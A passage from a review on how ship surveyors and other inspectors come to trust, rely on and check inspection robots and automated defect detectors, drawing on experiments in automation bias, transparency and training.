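Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. *Performance* is what the system has done so far, such as how often its readings were right. *Process* is how it works, for example whether ultrasound suits the surface. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. A crawler's excellent record on flat plate is weak evidence that its readings on welds will be right if its designers never meant it to measure welds.

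Trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one. But stable trust is useful only if the information is sound, and each of the three kinds can reveal weaknesses in the others. For example, a surveyor who knows that the drone estimates its position from its camera view has a reason to look for skipped bays among identical structural frames, even if the drone has never reported one. This does not show whether teaching surveyors how a system works makes them rely on it more appropriately.

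Experience with a system is only one source of trust. In a review also called *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 127 experimental studies from 2002 to 2013 and divided trust into three layers:

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances, such as a surveyor's workload or the danger of entering the tank.
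- **Learned trust** comes from what the person knows about the system and has experienced with it.

Two surveyors can therefore watch the same flight and trust the drone to different degrees. The scepticism that people in the trade described may be partly dispositional, in which case a good demonstration would change it slowly. It may instead have been learned from earlier equipment failures.

A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make someone a careless supervisor. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say that this needs more research. The result is at least a reason not to pick the people who seem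 most suspicious of technology as drone supervisors.

A surveyor who first sees an outside supplier's robot on the morning of the survey has almost no learned trust in it. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *swift trust* for the provisional trust that people extend in a newly formed team. This trust is based partly on information from elsewhere, such as certificates and past dealings with the robot's provider, and the surveyor may have no other information.

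### How trust changes after successes and failures

How much should one failure lower an inspector's trust? Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer for someone who starts with no idea of a robot's reliability. It estimates the chance of success on the next flight as

(successes so far + 1) / (flights so far + 2)

After three successful flights, the estimate is 80%, and a failure on the fourth lowers it to 67%. After 98 successful flights, the estimate is 99%, and a failure on the next lowers it only to 98%. A sharp drop in trust after an early failure can therefore be reasonable. But if the robot hasn't changed, 98 successes and one failure should give the same estimate in any order. An inspector who still distrusts a robot after 98 good flights because the first one failed is giving that failure too much weight. A software update would be a good reason to give more weight to recent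 flights.

These estimates assume that the inspector can tell a success from a failure, which isn't possible with a skipped bay that nobody notices.

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) studied how a run of successes affects how often people check a robot's work. The study asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip with no way to check on the cat and a boring drive to a village where they could check and call for help if necessary. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days. Participants' trust rose quickly with repeated successes, and they checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect.

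Participants who checked less after three perfect weeks weren't necessarily complacent, since they had good evidence that the robot worked. They also gave more weight to their own experience than to other people's, which is the more useful result for inspection. A surveyor might likewise give less weight to a warning from a colleague on another ship, even though rare failures are more likely to show up in the combined records of many surveyors.

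A failure can also affect how people behave towards the robot. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) describes an experiment in which 54 people moved boxes in a computer game with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot failed to do its job properly. These participants trusted and liked the robot less, and they became less trustworthy partners themselves, which in this research includes being less willing to help. A technician may therefore take longer to free a crawler that has got stuck twice before, or to clean the plate in front of it.

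Losing trust in a robot doesn't always stop people from relying on it. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues with an emergency guide robot. When smoke spread and a fire alarm sounded, participants followed the robot even if it had performed badly in a demonstration or they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In earlier experiments in virtual environments, people hadn't followed a faulty robot. A ship's departure time could have a similar, though weaker, effect on a surveyor, who might rely on a system despite having lost trust in it.

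After a robot fails, its supplier will usually want to repair the surveyor's trust. An apology or a smooth demonstration may do that without making the robot any better. A more useful approach is to identify the conditions that caused the failure, such as dust on the camera, and show in a new test that the robot now works in them. If it still can't handle dust, the surveyor should trust it again in clean tanks but remain wary of it in dusty ones.

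### How much trust is enough?

How much trust a person needs before leaving a machine in control depends on the risk. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examined this using about 200 hours of tests of a small two-seat aeroplane that could fly itself. They cite meta-analyses by Hancock and colleagues among the evidence that trust depends on the person, the machine and the task. They were interested in how trust changes during a flight.

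Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment. They also rated how much trust they would have needed to leave the system in control. The pilot was likely to intervene when trust fell below this threshold.

The threshold was low while the aircraft taxied, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch at the risky moments. Trust itself grew slowly during cruise, where the system always flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. Pilots sometimes took over while taxiing because the system drove too gently for their taste. They also preferred to fly some violent test manoeuvres themselves, although they knew the system had finer control.

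A surveyor might need little trust in a drone to let it film a broad area of sound plating, but much more to let it film a bracket with a history of cracks. If the surveyor takes over at the bracket, the drone's maker shouldn't conclude that the surveyor trusts the drone less than before. The surveyor might also take over because the drone is slow, which has little to do with safety.

The flight-test study illustrates the theory better than it tests it. The participants rated their trust after the flights, partly by looking at when the pilot had disengaged the system, so low trust and disengagement were likely to coincide. Most of the researchers also worked for Ribbit, which developed the system.

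### Asking, watching and wiring people up

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust, because trust is an attitude and people can report it. However, they interrupt the work, and a rating given at the end of an inspection may not reflect doubt the inspector felt partway through. BUGWRIGHT2's engineers wanted to put questions in the virtual reality display. Schroepfer and colleagues thought users could answer them there without leaving the task.

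People's trust ratings are only a rough guide to whether they follow a system's advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI system more were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less.

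Researchers can more easily record behaviour without interrupting anyone, for example by counting how often a surveyor opens the raw images, repeats a reading or stops a drone. But these actions depend on workload, tiredness and the time available as well as on trust. A surveyor may skip the raw images because they trust the software or because the yard is about to close the tank.

Researchers have tried to track trust continuously with physiological measurements. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Sensors recorded their heart, skin and brain activity, breathing and eye movements, and the computer recorded their clicks. The researchers combined these data with information about each person's background to predict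 the trust that participants reported on a slider. Their model predicted about 64% of the variation in those ratings on trials that hadn't been used to build it.

That is a good result for moment-to-moment changes, but the researchers didn't test the model on new people. Surveyors are also unlikely to wear electrodes on their heads while inspecting a tank. Even a perfect model would only predict the rating someone would have given on the slider. The system in the experiment was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and researchers can't tell from a rating whether a person trusted it on the occasions when it was right.

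### Two rates for appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system at the right times, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure this. The person gives an answer, sees the system's advice and then gives a final answer, and the researchers compare both answers with the truth. Two rates matter:

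- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which they switched to the system's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Both rates are necessary because someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

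An inspector's agreement with a system does not measure whether the inspector's trust is justified. In a hypothetical test, two surveyors each judge whether 100 brackets are cracked, then see the software's verdicts. Each surveyor initially agrees with the software on 70 brackets, and the surveyor and software are both right on 65 of those. The surveyor is wrong and the software is right on another 20, and the reverse is true of the last 10.

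| | Surveyor A | Surveyor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the software is right | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Keeps own answer when the software is wrong | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Final agreement with the software | 89% | 89% |
| Final answers that are right | 92% | 76% |

Both surveyors also switch equally often, in 19 of the 30 cases where they initially disagreed with the software. But A ends up more accurate than the software, which is right on 85% of the brackets, while B barely improves on the 75% they would have scored alone. The 70 cases of initial agreement aren't evidence of reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, because the surveyor may have reached the same conclusion independently. The two rates leave out these cases, five of which the surveyor and the software both got wrong, so good rates don't mean that few cracks remain undetected.

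Combining everything into one score can also mislead. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. More detailed displays raised the share of cases in which people correctly followed or overrode it from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI. People improved mainly because they followed the advice more often, and they got no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. Across the whole experiment, they overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice.

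Difficult decisions seem to make overreliance more likely. In a laboratory experiment with 34 people, *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* found that people relied on AI appropriately when decisions took little mental effort but tended to rely on it too much when decisions were hard. Deciding whether a faint line beside a weld is a crack could well be hard, and a surveyor might want help most where the software is also least reliable.

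To know when to switch, people also have to judge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that an illusion of competence can stop people from relying on AI systems appropriately. The study measured this illusion as the number of answers people thought they had got right minus the number they actually got right. Surveyors can rarely make this comparison, because nobody tells them about most of the cracks they miss. In the crawler example, distrusting the readings near welds isn't enough reason to replace them with hand measurements. If the technician were right only 75% of the time there, the crawler's 80% would still be better.

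Few researchers have measured appropriate reliance in skilled workers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used novices, and the tasks mostly came from education, business or leisure. A trial on steel with known defects could measure both rates if surveyors gave their own verdict before seeing the system's. Nobody can calculate these rates on a working ship, where the steel's true condition is unknown at the time of inspection.

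### When several people trust several robots

When an operator, a surveyor and an owner use a drone, a crawler and an underwater vehicle, there are nine pairings of a person with a robot. Each person also trusts the other two to some degree, which adds six more relationships. An average trust score for the team would hide most of the important differences between these relationships.

The three people may be trusting the drone to do different things. The operator trusts it to stay in the air, the owner trusts it to finish before the ship is due to sail, and the surveyor trusts its pictures to show cracks. The drone could stay in the air and finish on time but take pictures that don't show cracks, in which case only the surveyor's trust would be unjustified.

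Much of the surveyor's trust in the robots also depends on the operator. Suppose the operator attaches the crawler's readings to the right plate 95% of the time, whether or not the readings are correct. Then only 76% of the report's entries near welds would have both the right thickness and the right plate. A surveyor who knew the crawler's exact accuracy would still overtrust the report.

People can also mistake each other's trust for independent evidence. If the owner trusts the crawler because the surveyor does, and the surveyor trusts it because the operator does, all three are relying on the operator's experience. The BUGWRIGHT2 team held briefings and debriefings, and also mapped the steps of tasks such as measuring plate thickness. Schroepfer and colleagues describe this mapping as a way to show who depends on whom and where people disagree.

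A surveyor who disagrees with the operator about a crawler may be the only one who has noticed its problem with welds, so in a debriefing the team should try to find out who is right before trying to reach agreement.

### Does trust need managing, or only reliance?

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to manage people's trust. Raees and Papangelis argue for focusing on reliance, because trust scores don't show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. A ship's safety depends on which readings somebody repeats, not on how the surveyor feels about the crawler. A classification society that knew the crawler's two error rates could require a second reading near every weld, which would protect the ship whether or not the surveyor trusted the crawler.

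Lee and See give the best reason to care about trust itself, which is that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully and when no procedure fits the situation. For example, a rule about welds doesn't help a surveyor whose crawler starts giving odd readings on a patch of old repairs. Whether the surveyor stops to investigate may depend on how much they trust the crawler. Trust also affects whether people use a robot at all. Surveyors can report their trust during a real survey, before anyone can tell which readings were wrong.

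Much of the disagreement is about how many of a system's failures people can foresee. For failures that testers have measured, a rule about what to recheck is more dependable than trying to adjust an inspector's trust. For the rest, trust still matters, but raising it shouldn't be a goal in itself. If surveyors trust a supplier's crawler more than they did last year, that is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before or the crawler has got better.

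## Does understanding a system help people rely on it correctly?

Experiments only partly support the idea that teaching people about a machine corrects misplaced trust in it. Some kinds of knowledge lead people to check the right things. For example, a surveyor who knows that a crawler measures badly near welds can repeat the readings taken there. Other kinds mainly make people more comfortable with the machine. Nobody seems to have tested this on ship surveyors, so the evidence comes from students at simulators, ships' navigators and research on self-driving cars.

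### How knowledge could change what a surveyor does

Knowledge of what a robot can do, where it fails and who does which part of the work still applies on the next ship. What the robot is doing, why, and how certain its estimates are may change within a minute, and a surveyor gets most of this information from a display.

Surveyors with lasting knowledge of a system can target their checks before anything goes wrong. For example, they can check areas with identical frames, where a drone that navigates by camera may skip a bay. Knowledge of the system's current state can help surveyors decide when to step in, but only for problems that the system detects. They also need lasting knowledge to interpret the system's readings. A position confidence of 60% means little to a surveyor who doesn't know whether a drone with that reading is usually off by a hand's width or by a whole frame.

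To improve on a system's results, people need to know which of its results to doubt. Suppose software judges whether brackets are cracked and is right 90% of the time. A surveyor who accepts every verdict is also right 90% of the time. One who takes the figure as a reason to accept nine verdicts in ten, without regard to the steel, is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Overruling the software helps only if more than half of the overruled verdicts were wrong. Since there are nine right verdicts for every wrong one, the surveyor has to overrule wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate of right ones. Knowing the 90% figure doesn't help with that, but knowing that most of the errors occur under loose rust might. (The sum treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they aren't on a ship.)

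Understanding a system can also raise people's trust in it without reducing its errors or helping them tell good results from bad. People may feel safer with a machine they can explain, and an error is easier to dismiss as an exception when its cause is known.

### Telling people that a system can fail, and why

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

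The explanation therefore corrected undertrust in good aids, but it could also encourage people to rely on an aid that wasn't good enough to justify it. A supplier might truthfully tell a surveyor that its software sometimes mistakes a scratch for a crack because both are thin dark lines. That makes the false alarms easier to accept, but the surveyor learns nothing about how often they happen or about the cracks that the software misses.

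A general warning doesn't seem to be enough either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with instruments alone, and half also had a computer aid. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were 100% reliable, and told the aided half that the computer was highly reliable but not infallible. The aided half still did worse, although they could check the computer against the instruments. Because every aided volunteer got the warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped.

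Telling people how reliable a system is may not be enough for them to rely on it correctly. In the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, participants knew that the drones were about 90% reliable, but they still left the most wrong labels uncorrected when the drones confirmed their own identifications. Participants could infer from the 90% figure that some labels were wrong, but not which ones. Every participant had this figure, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of disclosing it.

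### Letting people see it fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

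The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. These students logged every fault, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they couldn't overlook the aid's failures. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

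| | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experience made a large difference at the first missed fault. By the second, the groups were almost equal, presumably because the warning-only group had learned the same lesson from the first. Surveyors can't count on learning this way in a ballast tank, because they may never find out that a bay was skipped, whereas in a simulated spacecraft it soon becomes clear that something is wrong.

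The training did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid instead gave false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the gauges any more often while it was silent. In both experiments, people learned to doubt the function they had seen fail. Lee and See describe this as functional specificity. It is desirable because a drone that skips bays may still take excellent pictures. But a surveyor who has practised finding skipped bays may be no better at catching a wrong crack verdict, so training would have to include each kind of failure that matters.

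Checking more doesn't guarantee a better decision. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. A surveyor can likewise look at the right picture and still accept the software's mistake.

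With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, and a moderate effect on the wrong diagnosis could have gone unnoticed. The students were also tested straight after the training, whereas a surveyor may take a course months before the drone first skips a bay.

These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to report, because people use the system instead of searching for themselves. Some of the trained students still overlooked faults the system had missed, so the conclusion holds if "prevented" means eliminated, but it would be too strong if it meant that training never helps.

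Seeing an aid fail may even make people check it more than they need to. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected later behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who had seen failures checked the gauges about a third more often. That was probably worthwhile with an aid that missed one fault in seven. But if a drone skips only one bay in a thousand, a course with many skipped bays could lead surveyors to make unnecessary checks, so the instructor should also tell them the real rate.

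A course for surveyors could use recorded flights through a test structure with known defects, like the one in Genoa. In one recording the drone would skip a bay, in another its position would be off by one frame, and in a third the software would miss a crack. Trainees would write down what they found before the instructor showed them the answer.

### Showing what the system is doing

*Transparency* is the extent to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and with what confidence. Engineers sometimes use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for remote control so smooth that the operator forgets the machine is there. A pilot steering a drone through a manhole may want that, but the surveyor needs to see what the machine is doing, because its choice of path and its position errors affect what the pictures show.

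Chen and colleagues' Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model (2014) sorts the information on a display into three levels. Level 1 is the system's current state and goals, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions. A drone's display could show that the drone is filming bay 14 (level 1), that it has skipped an upper bracket because a pipe is in the way (level 2), and that the finished footage will lack that bracket (level 3). Designers can also show how uncertain this information is.

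In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, eight of which used Chen's model. The overall trend favoured transparency. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, greater transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload.

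The results of individual experiments were less consistent. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, which found that more transparency didn't reliably improve performance. One of them also reported signs of added workload in an experiment that measured pupil size. The results are hard to compare partly because researchers who use the same model put different information on the same level. About half of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' own review were military, and none came from shipping. Their review counted improvements, declines and null results but didn't estimate the average size of the effect.

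Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes this review and then studies transparency at sea. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Five navigators then helped develop displays of an autonomous system's reasoning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues describe the final experiment in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. In it, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, which van de Merwe takes as support for transparent design.

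This experiment is more relevant to surveyors than most because the navigators were professionals. But a navigator can check a ship's planned turn against the traffic and the collision rules, while a surveyor who sees why software passed a bracket still has to judge the steel without a rule that gives the answer. Understanding a system's plan better also does not necessarily lead people to accept good plans and reject bad ones.

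*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) examined how people respond to advice from a collision-avoidance aid. In an earlier experiment, participants did better when they followed the aid, but they followed it less when its advice broke the procedure they had learned, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. The researchers then built that procedure into the aid and the scoring, and told participants so. Compliance was substantially higher in both new experiments than in the earlier one. But the aid's advice had also changed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of understanding the aid from the effect of getting advice that participants already agreed with.

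Research on self-driving cars suggests that explanations affect understanding more reliably than trust. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 papers to find lessons for autonomous ships. The effect on understanding was statistically significant in every case. Trust generally rose too, but not always significantly. In 12 of the papers the car drove itself entirely, so the participants were more like passengers than supervisors and had little opportunity to rely on the car too much or too little.

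### A good reason for a bad detour

A robot's explanation can keep trust stable even when the robot is about to fail. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, went on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot. The robot led each participant to a helicopter supply drop site while the participant counted barrels that might be bombs. It crossed a bridge as planned on the training run, but on the real mission it left the planned route without warning and headed for a riverbed.

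The robot gave half of the participants spoken updates and was silent for the other half. The updates included the reason for the detour, which was that the river had dried up and there was a faster way. Directly after the detour, participants who had heard the updates rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had not. Their trust had stayed stable, while the other group's had fallen. Half of each group then received a message that the detour had got them there two minutes early, and the other half that they had run into quicksand and the mission had failed. Final trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and this difference was about the same whether or not the robot had explained the detour.

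The explanation had the same wording in both versions of the mission. Just before the outcome, participants who had heard it trusted a robot heading for quicksand about as much as one taking a good shortcut. The explanation gave them a reason for the detour but no way to check it, and they could hardly have told the two cases apart because the river was out of sight when the robot began its detour.

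This would be easy to improve on in a ballast tank. If a drone skips a bracket because a pipe blocks the way, its message should include a picture of the pipe so that the surveyor can decide whether the drone could have gone round it.

The updates didn't increase the participants' reported workload or affect how well they counted barrels. But only one group heard a voice, so the voice itself may have raised trust, although the updates made no difference on the training run. The participants had to stay close to the robot, so Kox and colleagues measured trust but not reliance. Their results can't show whether an explanation would have stopped people from turning back when they should have.

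### Giving a whole team the same picture

A ship inspection also depends on what the pilot, the surveyor and the owner each believe about the robots. Schroepfer and colleagues proposed four ways to build *shared mental models* in BUGWRIGHT2, so that everyone makes similar and accurate predictions about what the robots will do.

In *cross-training*, people teach one another about their parts of the job. Before an inspection, for example, the engineers who built the robots could present each robot's abilities as a role in a scenario. Surveyors should also teach the pilots, who often lacked the vocabulary of ship structure in the Genoa trials. A surveyor could show them which brackets tend to crack and from what angle.

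Briefings at the start reveal how people's expectations differ. Their mental models then diverge again as they gain experience, because the pilot sees the drone drift while the surveyor sees only sharp pictures. Regular debriefings are meant to correct this.

The project's *joint mapping* of tasks draws on methods from work psychology and business process modelling, and covers what happens when something unusual occurs. A map of thickness measurement might show that the technician expects the surveyor to notice a reading on the wrong plate, while the surveyor assumes the technician has already checked the positions.

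*Role-based displays* give each person the information they need for their own work. A pilot might see battery level and distance to the steel, while a surveyor sees coverage and image quality. This keeps each screen manageable, but it can make it harder for the team to share an understanding of the system. If only the pilot's screen shows that the drone's position estimate is uncertain, the surveyor may accept the frame numbers in the report without question.

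Schroepfer and colleagues also describe cross-training as effective but, as with the briefings, give no measurements. A researcher could collect some without much difficulty by asking each person separately, before a flight, what the drone will do if it loses its position. The answers could then be compared with one another and with what the drone does in a test. Both comparisons matter because everyone might agree on a wrong answer, such as that the drone will stop and hover. The researcher would still need to record what people do when the drone fails.

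### What a one-page capability sheet would need to contain

The experts interviewed for BUGWRIGHT2 wanted precise examples of what a robot can and cannot do. A supplier could put these on a single page for the surveyor to read before the flight, separately from any statement of capability that the rules require. To be worth reading, each entry should be able to change something the surveyor does. The entries below are for an invented drone:

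| Entry on the sheet | What the surveyor could do |
|---|---|
| In tests, inspectors using the drone's pictures found 27 of 30 cracks on clean steel and 11 of 30 under loose rust | Accept pictures of clean brackets, but ask for rusty ones to be cleaned and filmed again |
| The recorded position can slip by one frame where frames look alike, with no warning | Look for a frame number in the pictures of each bay |
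| The drone warns of blur and poor light, but not of mud | Look for mud even if there is no warning |
| Nobody has tested the drone on cracks under intact coating | Treat a clean result there as no evidence |
| The pilot checks coverage before leaving the tank | Ask for the result before the crew closes the tank |
| The tests used software version 4 | Ask for new results if the drone runs version 5 |

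The first entry shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a surveyor estimates a 10% chance that a bracket is cracked, and nobody finds a crack in the drone's pictures. If false alarms are negligible, the chance falls to about 1% for a clean bracket but only to 6.6% for a rusty one. A surveyor who accepts a chance of up to 2% would pass the clean bracket and re-examine the rusty one. If the sheet gave only the combined result, 38 of 60, the estimate would be 3.9% for both, and the same surveyor would re-examine the clean bracket unnecessarily. A surveyor who accepts up to 5% would pass both, even though the rusty bracket's actual 6.6% is above that limit.

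The sheet should give counts as well as percentages. A result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 73% to 98%. If the rate were 73%, the chance of a crack in the clean bracket would be nearly 3%, so a cautious surveyor might want a larger test before relying on the pictures.

A sheet only gives surveyors information, and the evidence from Bahner and colleagues suggests that they would check for skipped bays more often if they had also seen the drone skip one. Researchers could test the sheet by giving it to half of a group of surveyors and having everyone assess the same footage of brackets whose condition is known. If the sheet works, the surveyors who have it should ask for a second look at more of the rusty brackets, but not at many more of the clean ones. If they accept more of both, the sheet has raised their trust without making that trust better calibrated.

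## How does automated defect detection change an inspector's judgement?

A surveyor who knows a detector's weaknesses still has to decide what to do with the images it flags and the ones it doesn't. In the earlier example of 1,000 drone images, the detector flagged 18 of the 20 defects. Finding the other two depends on the surveyor, who may search differently once the flags are on the screen.

### False flags and unflagged defects

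Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which researchers call *commission* and *omission*. In an inspection, commission means accepting the software's flag when there is no defect, and omission means overlooking a real defect because the software didn't flag it.

On a ship, omission is usually worse, because a closer check will probably expose a false flag, but nobody goes back to a crack that isn't in the report. The detector in the example also raises 49 false flags. Even if the surveyor accepted them all, the two misses would do more harm in total, provided each was at least 25 times as harmful as an unnecessary check.

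Because unflagged images rarely contain defects, a surveyor who stops looking at them properly will still be right almost every time, which makes errors of omission hard to notice. People may also stop searching sooner when the software has flagged nothing. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* derives this prediction from a model of how people search.

A computer aid can greatly reduce detection rates. In a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reported in Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), students with a computer aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for students without one. About 65% also followed wrong advice despite evidence against it. The students weren't pilots, and professionals might do better.

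### What airport screeners miss

Airport security screening resembles reviewing drone footage. Screeners search images for rare and dangerous objects, often with software that marks suspicious areas. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives hidden in electronic devices. One group worked unaided, and the others had software that marked possible explosives. The software found 75% of the bombs and gave a false alarm on 9% of the images without a bomb. Only about 4% of the images contained a bomb, so about 27% of the alarms were correct, the same share as in the drone example.

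The software helped screeners find bombs in devices that went through the scanner separately. But the screeners missed most of the bombs it didn't mark. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to screeners relying on the software too much. When the devices stayed inside the bags, which made the images more cluttered, screeners also ignored many of the software's alarms.

A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analysed data from 99. The software again found 75% of the bombs and gave false alarms on 7% of the other images. The screeners found 90 to 93% of the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of those the software missed.

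Two differences between the experiments could explain this. In 2022, the electronic devices could conceal the wires and other parts that screeners learn to recognise. Bombs also appeared in 12% of images in the 2025 experiment, about three times the 2022 rate. Professionals evidently don't always stop searching when software flags nothing, but they may be more likely to overlook a target that is both rare and hard to see, such as a hairline crack in a dirty tank.

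The 2025 experiment mainly studied what happens when the software marks something harmless as a possible explosive while a gun or knife lies elsewhere in the bag. When the software made this error, the share of knives that screeners found was about eight percentage points lower. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller. Software on a ship might similarly mark a patch of rust, and the surveyor might grade the rust without noticing a crack at the other end of the bracket. Scoring by whole image would count this as a success, because the software flagged an image that contained a defect.

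Experimenters usually make targets more common than they are in practice to get enough data. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the images contained a gun or a knife. In the 2025 experiment, 24% contained a prohibited item, compared with about 2 to 4% at real checkpoints, even with planted items. Huegli and colleagues therefore expect misplaced flags to do more harm in real work.

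### Wrong advice in welds and X-rays

Bertović tested people closer to ship inspection, 70 trainees in non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as ultrasound to find flaws without cutting a part open. She analysed the results of 68 of them. The trainees checked a weld report supposedly written by an automated aid. They could compare it with seven images from an eddy-current test, which reveals flaws by how they disturb electric currents in the metal. The images showed 36 flaws, and Bertović had planted seven errors in the report: three missing flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

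On average, the trainees failed to report 1.75 of the three flaws the aid had missed. They also left about half of the wrong sizes and half of the false alarms uncorrected, and every trainee accepted at least one error. Screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that those who overlooked two or three of the missed flaws had zoomed in less often than the others. Every trainee had the aid, though, so the experiment can't show how many flaws they would have missed without it. Some trainees may have been unable to recognise the flaws.

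The trainees raised detection from 91% with the aid alone to 94%, but they lowered the share of flaws sized correctly from 94% to 86%. Bertović suspects that many trainees misunderstood or misapplied the sizing rule. A surveyor who checks a detector's work could likewise catch a crack it missed but replace a correct measurement with a wrong one.

Bertović summarises a mammography experiment that, unlike her own, compared people working with and without the software. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) asked experienced readers to examine 60 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers with the software found fewer of the 20 cancers it had got wrong than readers who saw the same X-rays without it, so the difficulty of those cancers can't fully explain the misses. However, failing on two-thirds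 of the cancers is unusually poor, and a better aid might have a different effect.

Experience seems to protect people from some kinds of wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. With false flags from the AI, inexperienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable 7 times out of 30, down from 19. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

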